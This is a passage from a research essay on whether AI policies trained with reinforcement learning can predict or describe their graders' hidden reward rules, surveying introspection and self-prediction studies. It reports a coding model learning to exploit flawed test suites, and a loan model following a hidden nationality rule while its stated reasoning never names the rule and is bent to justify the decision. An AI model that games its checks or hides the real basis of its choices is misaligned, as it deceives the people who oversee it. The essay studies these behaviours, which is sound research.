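A low error can also be uninformative. If most scores lie between 5 and 7, a policy that always predicts 6 will seldom be far off. Zhang and colleagues had a model predict a judge's scores from 0 to 9 on five attributes. To discourage such constant predictions, they measured agreement as (1 − MAE/9)², where MAE is the mean absolute error, intending to penalize large mistakes more heavily. Before any training on the task, their model reached 0.63 on one test set, which corresponds to an error of about 1.8 points.

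In their results, absolute scores also depended on the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model's answers received an average quality score of 0.64 from GPT-5.4, 0.58 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But all three judges ranked the untrained model and the two trained versions in the same order.

Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the scale, but a few extreme scores can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one outlier produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall's τ. If the experimenter pools answers to different prompts, easy prompts can also inflate the Pearson correlation. Pairwise accuracy within each prompt is probably the best main measure for grader prediction.

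Experimenters need to decide in advance how to score ties, because simple grading rules produce many of them. If the grader rewards only answers that contain "copper", and two of five answers do, six of the ten pairs have a winner and the other four tie. Deutsch and colleagues found that versions of τ treat ties very differently. In one of their examples, six of 15 pairs should have tied but the forecast ranked them, and it still scored a perfect 1 on three versions of τ. They recommend an accuracy measure that counts a correctly predicted tie as correct. If the model must choose between two answers, it can't predict a tie, so the simplest approach is to leave out the pairs that the grader ties.

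If the policy gives every answer to a prompt the same score, many versions of τ are undefined for that prompt, and analysts often drop the prompt from the average. A policy could then improve its result by predicting ties wherever the ranking is hard. Counting each predicted tie as half right prevents this.

### The grader's rule and the acquired rule

The policy's predictions can be scored against either the rule the grader applied or the rule the policy acquired. Suppose the travel grader rewards only rivers, but the policy has learned to favour water in general, including lakes. The experimenter shows it an answer with a lake and a slightly better answer without one, and asks which the grader would score higher. If the policy picks the answer with the lake, its prediction is correct about its own behaviour but wrong about the grader.

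The experimenter wrote the grader's rule, or logged its scores, but has to estimate the acquired rule from behaviour. One way is to show the policy many new pairs, ask which answer it would choose, and fit a logistic regression:

P(chooses the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢdᵢ))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two answers on feature i, and wᵢ is the weight that the policy appears to give that feature. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If two answers differ only in that one mentions a river, and the policy chooses that one 88% of the time, the weight for rivers is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If it chooses an answer that mentions a lake over one that mentions no water 73% of the time, the weight for lakes is about 1. These weights aren't in the grader's points, but their ratio shows that the policy gives a lake about half the weight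 of a river, although the grader gives lakes no points.

Plunkett and colleagues used this method with 50 new choices for each set of five weights. They divided each difference by the attribute's range, so that capacity in litres and noise in decibels were on comparable scales. They also gave the regression a prior that favoured weights near zero. Otherwise, the estimates can grow without limit when a model always chooses the same way.

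The experimenter should also count how often the policy mentions lakes in new answers it writes, because it might mention them constantly and still show no preference for them when choosing between two answers.

The grader and the policy both prefer a river to no river, so most pairs can't separate the two keys, but the lake pairs can. If the policy keeps writing about lakes but predicts that the grader would prefer the slightly better answer without one, it isn't just describing its own habits.

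### Noise and the number of pairs

A model asked the same question twice may give different answers. Yagubyan asked two judging models to compare each pair of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The answers in each pair were close in quality and appeared in random order, which made consistent verdicts harder to reach. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. If the experimenter can read the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", most of these repeats are unnecessary.

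Some of the variation comes from position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judging models on the same pairs in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer, although it had favoured the first in Yagubyan's experiment. A fixed correction for position would therefore be risky. Showing every pair in both orders works better, because a policy that always picks the second answer then scores exactly 50%.

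Position bias is a bigger problem for grader prediction than for ordinary judging. Experimenters often want pairs that differ only in the quirk, and the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes. Having the model rank a long list instead doesn't solve the problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that position bias was greatest when a model ranked a whole list directly, and smallest when it compared the answers in pairs first.

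The grader can be inconsistent too. A text search for "copper" always gives the same result, but a judging model may not. When Huang and colleagues had the same grader score the same answers twice, the scores differed, and a change in one answer's score shifted the advantages of the whole group. This inconsistency also limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose two scorings agree on 82% of pairs, and each has the same independent chance of departing from the grader's usual verdict. That chance is then 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Even a policy that predicted the usual verdict on every pair would match a single scoring only 90% of the time. Averaging several scorings gives a more reliable answer key.

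A small effect also needs many pairs. With 100 pairs, a policy that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a result of 55% means very little. With 50 pairs, it takes 33 correct answers, or 66%, to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. The approximate number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing that threshold depends on how accurate the policy really is:

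| True accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Comparing the model with a control twin takes roughly twice as many pairs for each model, although fewer may be enough if both models answer the same pairs.

These figures assume independent pairs. Asking about one pair eleven times makes the prediction for that pair more reliable, but the eleven predictions still count as one pair. Ten pairs built from five answers aren't independent, because each answer appears in four pairs and a policy that misjudges one answer can get all four wrong. The safest plan is to use one pair per prompt, or to treat each prompt as a single unit when calculating the margin of error.

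Even with 780 independent pairs, the result applies only to the policy that answered them. Another training run with the same grader might produce a policy that predicts better or worse. Zhang and colleagues trained each version of their model only once and note that they couldn't measure this variation. To claim that policies in general can predict their graders, an experimenter needs to test several separately trained policies, preferably with different hidden rewards.

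## How can knowledge of the grader be told apart from a good guess?

A travel assistant that predicts its grader's scores well may still know nothing about the grader. It may be judging generic quality, which is most of what the grader scores. It may be using common sense, for example that graders tend to like long, well-organised answers. It may have worked out the rule during the test by noticing that its earlier answers in the conversation keep mentioning rivers. Or it may favour text that resembles its own, which mentions rivers after training.

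### What a total score hides

Suppose an experimenter tests two models on 1,000 pairs of answers. In 200 of these, the disagreement pairs, the grader scores the worse answer higher because it mentions a river. One model judges by quality alone and is always right about which answer is better. The other has learned about the river bonus but judges quality less reliably.

| | 800 ordinary pairs | 200 disagreement pairs | All 1,000 pairs |
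|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by quality alone | 800 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 800 right (80%) |
| Knows the quirk | 680 right (85%) | 140 right (70%) | 820 right (82%) |

The models' overall accuracy differs by only two percentage points, which is too little to tell them apart even with 1,000 pairs. They give different answers on 260 pairs, where the model that knows the quirk is right on 140 and the other on 120. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. On the disagreement pairs alone, the model that knows the quirk is right 70% of the time and the other is never right.

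In practice, a judge of quality would not score exactly 0%, because it makes mistakes. If it misjudges quality on 40% of pairs, it gets 40% of the disagreement pairs right by accident, and an experimenter could mistake this for partial knowledge of the river bonus. The experimenter can check for this using the ordinary pairs, where the same judge would score only about 60%. For a fair comparison, the ordinary pairs should be as close in quality as the disagreement pairs.

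*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether a model's internal activity contains special information about the correctness of its answers. If two models fail on the same hard questions, the activity of either one will predict the other's mistakes. The study therefore tests only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

### What each control removes

Disagreement pairs control for generic quality, but a model could still judge them correctly by guessing that graders like rivers, or by preferring rivers itself. Ruling out those explanations requires other controls.

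| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | Quality judgements and common sense that the model already had | Side effects of training |
| A control twin with a random reward | The same, plus most side effects of training | A habit of preferring rivers |
| A control twin with the opposite reward | Guesses about what graders usually like | A habit of preferring rivers |
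| Another model shown the same outputs | Anything a reader could infer from the outputs | A habit of preferring rivers |
| A fresh context window for each question | A rule inferred from earlier answers | All the other explanations |
| Outputs written by other models | A preference for the model's own wording | A preference for rivers, whoever wrote about them |

The easiest comparison is with the untrained model, and it is necessary because untrained models can already predict a judge's scores fairly well. But if the assistant gets 15% of the disagreement pairs right before training and 45% afterwards, it may only have become worse at judging quality.

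A control twin helps tell knowledge from guessing because it goes through similar training. In one version, the grader still scores quality but gives the two-point bonus to answers at random, so the twin receives equally noisy scores but has no river rule to learn. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) notes that the limits PPO and GRPO place on each update make a model's outputs less varied even when the rewards are random. The river assistant will have changed in this way too, so the random twin is a better comparison than the untrained model. The experimenter should still count the rivers in the twin's answers, in case it picked up the habit by accident.

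In the other version, the grader deducts two points for mentioning a river. The experimenter shows both assistants pairs of equally good answers that differ only in whether they mention a river. Suppose the assistant trained on the bonus predicts that its grader will prefer the river answer in 75% of pairs. If the assistant trained on the penalty also predicts 75% for its own grader, both are probably guessing. If it predicts 30%, the 45-percentage-point difference must come from their training.

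If an outside model sees only the test pairs, its score shows how much anyone could guess from the pairs alone. If it also reads a few hundred of the assistant's ordinary answers, it may notice how often they mention rivers and infer the grader's rule. When it then predicts as well as the assistant does, the test gives no evidence that the assistant knows anything about its grader, though it might. Developers would also have little reason to ask the assistant, because they could ask the outside model instead.

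It is easy to ask for a model's self-report in a fresh context window. Plunkett and colleagues never let a model make choices and report its weights in the same conversation, so it couldn't infer the weights from those choices. The experimenter should also leave scored examples out of the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment that gave models example sentences with labels calculated from the models' own internal activity. The models then labelled new sentences correctly, which looked like access to their internal states. But on one kind of label, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well. For the other kind, the researchers broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The models had probably learned a pattern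 from the examples. Scored answers included only to explain the task could teach the travel assistant about rivers in the same way.

### A preference for its own text

Comparing the river assistant with any of the twins can't rule out habit. The river assistant writes about rivers more than they do, so it may choose river answers because they look familiar.

Models react differently to their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five large models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain about the next word when reading its own answer. The effect was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was absent from a large model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in the one model they followed through each stage of training. A policy could therefore have a signal that a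 text resembles its own, but these results don't show that the signal affects its choices.

Studies disagree about how much judging models favour their own answers. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the mistake, not because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally inferior one. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some favouritism remained. On a set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% chance of being the better one, 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

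*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also found favouritism after allowing for quality. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the texts each judge found most predictable, to test whether familiarity explained the bias. On a scale where 1 means no favouritism, the result was still 1.48 for computer code but only 1.03 for health answers. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for each judge's severity. However, judges scored the same text differently when told who had written it. Test items for grader prediction should therefore not identify their authors.

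Since the size of the effect is uncertain, it makes sense to include pairs in which habit and knowledge lead to different choices. The experimenter can pair one of the assistant's own answers that doesn't mention a river with an equally good answer by another model that does. An assistant that favours its own wording will pick its own answer, and one that knows about the bonus will pick the other.

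The assistant may still predict higher scores for river answers only because training has made any sentence about a river familiar to it, whoever wrote the sentence. To test this, the experimenter can calculate the probability the assistant assigns to each answer and select pairs in which the river answer is less probable. If the assistant still predicts that the grader will score the river answer higher, familiarity is a poor explanation.

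### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that a model can judge what it knows better than a second model trained on the same data can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for behaviour by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model saw the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and had to say what the second character of its answer would be if asked for the next country. A model that would answer "Togo" should say "o". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and trained a different model on 30,000 questions about the first model. If the outside model had equally good evidence, any remaining advantage for the first model should come from access to itself.

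On six datasets held out of training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't be explained by one model being more capable. Extra data barely helped GPT-4o predict Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Before being trained to predict behaviour, the models did about as well as a rule that always gave the most common answer.

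The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training. They then asked it to predict its behaviour on prompts where that behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

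In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a discussion of this work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter offered the more modest explanation that the trained models may have learned to treat "what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?". A reply argued that a model still needs some access to itself to get the letter right when other models would answer differently. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the letter.

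A model's ability to predict its own answers would be of limited use for predicting its grader's scores. The travel assistant could predict that it would mention the Danube, but to predict its score it would also have to infer that it mentions rivers because doing so earned points.

Later studies have questioned whether models have special access to themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They asked 21 models, without extra training, which of two sentences was grammatical, and checked which one the model assigned the higher probability. They left out pairs that nearly every model answered the same way, which reduced 1,048 pairs to 294. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-copy that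 differed only in its random starting point. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at estimating their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, than at estimating another model's.

Some newer evidence also supports special access. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without extra training on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own answer. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large about 2% of the time. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger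 ones. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports evidence against special access. A model trained to predict which answers many different models would get right was just as accurate about the other models' answers as about its own.

Similarity between the models being compared could explain much of this disagreement. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what parts of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity represented. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3 8B, from another company, scored 70.3. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, so a closely related model did as well as the model itself. Naphade and colleagues and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mostly compared models that were less alike than these two Llama models.

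For grader prediction, the outside model should therefore be a control twin, a model as similar as possible to the policy but trained with a different grader. A near-copy trained with the same grader wouldn't work as a control, because its training should also have given it knowledge of that grader.

### Self-knowledge or a theory of AI assistants?

*Strangers to Themselves* is the most thorough attempt so far to separate what a model knows about itself from what it knows about AI assistants in general. It tested 12 model versions from six companies on nine kinds of behaviour. One was sycophancy, measured as how often a model gave up a correct answer after a user objected. The researchers measured this rate separately for many school and university subjects, then asked the model to predict it. A good prediction would identify the subjects where the model gave in most often.

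They varied how much the model saw and who the question was about. The table gives average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions did not track the measurements.

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (about themselves) |
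| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (an outside model, about this model) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (about themselves) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself never worked better than the alternatives. When the models were given the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The other models' average measured behaviour, which doesn't rely on self-reports, predicted it better still, at 0.53.

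One possible objection is that models behave so similarly that there is nothing individual to know. The researchers checked this by estimating how much of a model's behaviour the other models' average left unexplained:

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the individual model. This share was about 4% for accuracy on knowledge questions, where the same subjects are hard for all models, but up to about 97% for some tests in which models act as agents. There was therefore often individual variation that the models' self-reports could have captured, but they mostly missed it.

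Other checks gave similar results. When the models had seen the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. They predicted no better from their own past record than from another model's. The researchers also rewrote the task in the third person, in case the models were treating the question about AI in general as a question about themselves. This made almost no difference when the models had seen the exact questions, but when they had only a description, their predictions about AI in general became less accurate, falling to about the level of their predictions about themselves. Adding the models' answers about themselves to the other models' average improved prediction slightly, with a partial correlation of 0.12, but skill at reading the questions could also explain that. The largest models did no better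 than the small ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

Asking about "you" did clearly make the answers more flattering. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The researchers asked models to predict how accurately another model, identified by name, would answer particular knowledge questions. The models' predictions matched their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions had apparently triggered the models' own responses, which influenced their predictions. When asked about its grader, the travel assistant could likewise report its own reaction to two answers as its grader's preference.

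These results are a strong reason to use controls, but they are weaker evidence about whether grader prediction can work, because nobody had trained these models on a hidden reward and most of the questions were about broad tendencies rather than which of two answers would score higher.

### Training a model to know itself

The same researchers tried to teach models about themselves. They measured how much more often each of four models endorsed a behaviour when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. In training, a model saw example questions and had to predict how many of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate of "yes" answers.

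The training worked on new categories of question, but it also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. For Gemma 4 31B, which changed little, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Qwen2.5 72B changed more, and its predictions correlated better with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85).

The improvement was also narrow. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But the correlation between Gemma's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, which doesn't involve self-reports, also rose by 0.12. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used. Its accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its reports about its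 general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

An experimenter might want to give the travel assistant similar practice at predicting its grader. The practice would have to use other hidden rewards, because training on the river grader's own scores would teach the assistant the rule directly. The practice would change the assistant but not the grader, so the answer key would remain valid. The experimenter would need to check afterwards that the assistant still mentions rivers.

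## Can models report a rule they learned only from examples or rewards?

Nobody tells the travel assistant about its river bonus, so it can predict its grader's scores only if training left it with information it can use in an answer. No published study appears to test this from start to finish, though one experiment with coding models comes close. Other experiments test whether a model can describe a rule it learned from examples or rewards, but they don't ask the model about a grader.

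### A coding experiment that comes close

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems. The grader scored each program by the share of an incomplete set of tests that it passed. The tests also had three exploitable flaws. For example, a program could pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The model saw the problems but not the tests or a list of the flaws. By the end of training, about 65% of its programs passed the grader but failed nearly all of a second, complete set of tests.

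At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of problems and programs and asked three questions about each program. Did it solve the problem? Would "a limited proxy evaluator", such as an incomplete set of tests, accept it? Was there a specific way for it to pass such tests without solving the problem? Two judging models scored the replies from 0 to 5. For programs that exploited a flaw, the share of cases scoring at least 4 on all three questions rose from a baseline of about 15% to 77%. This share passed 35% about 40 steps before the model began exploiting flaws in more than a quarter of its own programs.

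These scores measure how specific the replies were, not whether they were correct. A reply to the second question earned a 4 if it tied its prediction to a particular limitation of the tests, and the judges were told to ignore the grader's actual score, so a detailed but wrong prediction could get full marks. The question's wording also hints that the tests have gaps, so a model that knows how tests usually fail could answer well just by reading the program.

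Some comparisons make general knowledge a less likely explanation. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different grader, without announcing the change. For three copies, only one of the flaws still earned points. Each copy came to exploit mostly that flaw, and its replies explained the flaw in more detail 12 to 17 steps before its programs exploited it more often. Another copy received random scores, and its share of detailed replies fell from 74% to about 15% within 70 steps. But random scores might make a model's replies vaguer on any subject, and this measure doesn't distinguish vagueness from ignorance.

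Another copy, trained with the complete tests, exploited flaws in 3% of its programs instead of 40%, but its share of detailed replies stayed near 73%. The replies therefore didn't just describe its current habits, and they didn't describe its current grader either, since the complete tests would have rejected the programs in question. The model could give the same reply as before because the question was about some limited evaluator, not the tests then in use.

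The same materials could support a direct test with only small changes. The experimenters know whether the grader accepted each program, so they could ask the model, "Would the tests used in your training accept this program?" and mark the answer right or wrong. The three copies with different flaws would serve as controls for one another, because a program that exploits one flaw would pass the tests used to train one copy and fail those used to train the others.

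The experiment also suggests that small models may be poor subjects. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 10% on the combined measure, compared with 62% for one with 7 billion. But the small model exploited flaws in only 8% of its programs, so it may have been rewarded for exploits too rarely to learn about them.

### Weights learned from examples

Plunkett and colleagues did check whether reports were correct, though they used no grader. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices, 50 from each of 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent had its own random weights for five attributes, and these weights appeared nowhere in the training data. They then asked each model to imagine being Macbeth, consider two flats, and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

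The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained versions' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains little of the result. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean getting the direction of a weight right about two times in three. At that accuracy, developers could use the reports as leads to check but could not rely on them alone.

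The river assistant would face a harder task because it would learn only from the scores of its own attempts, whereas Plunkett and colleagues' training data showed the right choice every time. Their models also spoke for a named character, such as Macbeth, so they may have learned a fact about that character rather than about themselves.

Singh and colleagues raise the related objection that training on Macbeth's choices may have stored a description of his preferences, and that the model may have looked up that description instead of observing how it made the choice. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. The objection matters less for grader prediction than for claims about introspection. Developers could use a stored fact such as "my grader likes rivers" just as well, although it might become outdated if later training changed the rule.

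Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report correctly, using the true weights of 50 agents, and tested them on the other 50. They then repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

A third experiment tested whether the practice helped with preferences that nobody had planted. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new agents, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, and then reported their weights. Practice on the original agents raised the correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these weights weren't random, so a model could use common sense about cereal both to choose and to report, and the two would agree without any self-knowledge.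 Comparing the reports with another model's guesses about Jean Valjean would help test this explanation. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement extends beyond choices of this kind.

The second experiment is more encouraging for grader prediction, because practice on some random rules helped with other random rules. The practice can also come from many models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made the copies describe those behaviours. An experimenter could train an add-on in the same way, using policies trained on hidden rewards that the experimenter knows, and then attach it to the river assistant.

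### Accurate reports can come late

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to make the intended choices well, and the weights they used had a correlation of about 0.9 with the intended weights. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its weights. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

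In a better-tuned version of the largest model, the reports improved long after the choices did:

| Training step | Intended weights and weights in use | Weights in use and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, this model had seen 32,000 example choices, or about 320 for each character. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the model could follow a rule but not report it. GPT-4o had reached 0.54 with only 50 different choices per agent, so models differ in how much training they need before they can report a rule.

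To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues taught both saved copies the preferences of new characters, one at a time, using the same data and only 24 training steps. For 32 characters, both copies learned the choices well, but the correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for the later copy and below 0.3 for the earlier one. Two models can therefore learn the same rule from the same examples and differ greatly in how well they report it. These cases don't show how common this is, because the researchers selected them for their contrast.

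The difference seems to depend on where a model stores the rule. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the later copy relied on changes from training that were five or six layers earlier than those in the first copy. The researchers suspect that a preference must be available early enough for the model to put it into words with its existing language abilities. They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model that reported badly when they trained all 40 layers. Its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, while training only the later layers gave a correlation near zero or negative.

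They also estimated which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same stored information as the choices, rather than on a separate description that happens to match. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is accurate.

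The delay doesn't always occur. In Gemma 4 31B, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, depending on the training settings. When the largest Qwen3 model could reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout the one run checked. But written reasoning might let a model try out some choices and infer the weights from them, which asking in a fresh conversation is meant to prevent.

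### A rule that the reasoning never names

The loan study, *Do models say what they learn?*, used rewards instead of examples. A 7-billion-parameter chat model read a description of an applicant, wrote out its reasoning, and recommended approval or rejection. During GRPO training, it earned up to two points for following a hidden rule (approve Canadians and reject Americans) and up to one point for correct formatting. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps.

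The model never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. Instead, the model changed its stated reasons to fit its recommendation. For one Canadian applicant, it dismissed a gap of $1,090 between income and expenses as minor. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality to American, it treated the same gap as a serious risk.

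The researchers then tested whether this reasoning affected the decision. They took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model produce a new recommendation. If the model based its decision directly on the application, the recommendation should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. Nationality therefore affected the recommendation mostly by determining whether the model's reasoning was favourable or unfavourable. Someone who read a single assessment would see the reasons that led to the decision, but not that nationality had influenced them.

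Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes, and this model rarely cited nationality before training. When the researchers planted other rules, the model came to cite the relevant attribute slightly more often if citing it had accompanied correct answers before training, and slightly less often if it had accompanied wrong ones. Only a rule about net income, an ordinary reason for a loan decision, regularly appeared in the reasoning. The instructions also asked the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, and its earlier training as a chat model may have discouraged it from citing nationality.

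These results don't show that the model couldn't have reported the rule, because the researchers read its reasoning but didn't ask what its grader rewarded. A simple follow-up would be to show the model an application with two recommendations and ask which its grader would score higher. The study is good evidence that developers shouldn't expect a hidden reward to appear in a model's reasoning unprompted.

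### Examples or rewards?

Agarwal's recipe experiment taught the same rule in both ways. In the version with examples, a program replaced the five banned ingredients in the untrained model's recipes, and the model then trained on the edited recipes. The other version used GRPO. Averaged over three runs of each, the results were:

| | Untrained | Examples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model chose none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
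| Banned ingredients named as ones it would avoid | 0.48 of 5 | 0.16 of 5 | 0.07 of 5 |
| Dishes for which it said a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Rewards preserved less of the model's ability to report the rule than examples did. Agarwal had expected the opposite, since a model has to infer what a reward is for. The edited recipes still contained plenty of ordinary cooking knowledge for the model to imitate, while the reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients. The result may apply more to penalties for words than to rewards in general, because a reward for mentioning rivers, for example, wouldn't train the assistant to avoid the word it needs to describe the rule.

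A few explicit descriptions of the rule didn't help either. Agarwal added 20 questions and answers that named all five ingredients to the example version's training data, where they made up about 2% of the total. The model still named only 0.16 of the five ingredients on average.

The study also reports that a model's answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it left out each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to the rule but can't list it on request. But the model in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, whereas both trained versions left out all five ingredients in more than 90% of their recipes. The test was probably run on a model that had not learned to avoid garlic, so it is weak evidence about whether a model that had learned to do so could report the rule.

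### Skills that models can't explain

A rule about nationality or garlic takes only a few words to state. In 2026, researchers tested harder cases by training Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, with no written reasoning before the answer:

- The sorting task required the models to put a list of numbers in increasing order.
- In the table task, the models looked up two symbols in one table to get two numbers, subtracted the smaller from the larger, and looked up the result in another table to get a colour. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction.
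- The grid game had one piece per player on a board of 16 squares. A piece could capture the other only when it moved from one of the "hot" squares, which formed a checkerboard pattern.
- In the chess task, the models gave the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules. Training improved accuracy on all four tasks, but it didn't improve the explanations of chess and the grid game. The models often invented rules for the grid game. They could usually explain the sorting, although they sometimes described the order as alphabetical. They could see the sorted list when they explained it, and increasing order is the first rule most people would guess.

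Another version of the table task shows why the untrained model is a necessary comparison. When the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, the trained model often stated it correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. Its correct answers are therefore not good evidence that it was reporting a rule it had learned.

The researchers also trained both models on the grid game with rewards, using GRPO, and let them reason freely before each move. Both models learned to play but not to state the correct rules. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b wrote that it didn't know the rules.

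These failures have more than one possible cause. The models had learned the tasks very narrowly and often did worse when the task changed slightly. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to explain anything related to chess coherently. A model in that state might fail to explain a rule it could otherwise have reported.

### Why do the results differ?

The most successful reports concern character traits. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained some models on examples of consistently risk-seeking decisions and others on consistently risk-averse ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the researchers asked a model trained on risky choices to describe its approach to choosing between two lotteries, it answered "risk-seeking". A single guess about what AI models are like couldn't be right for both groups.

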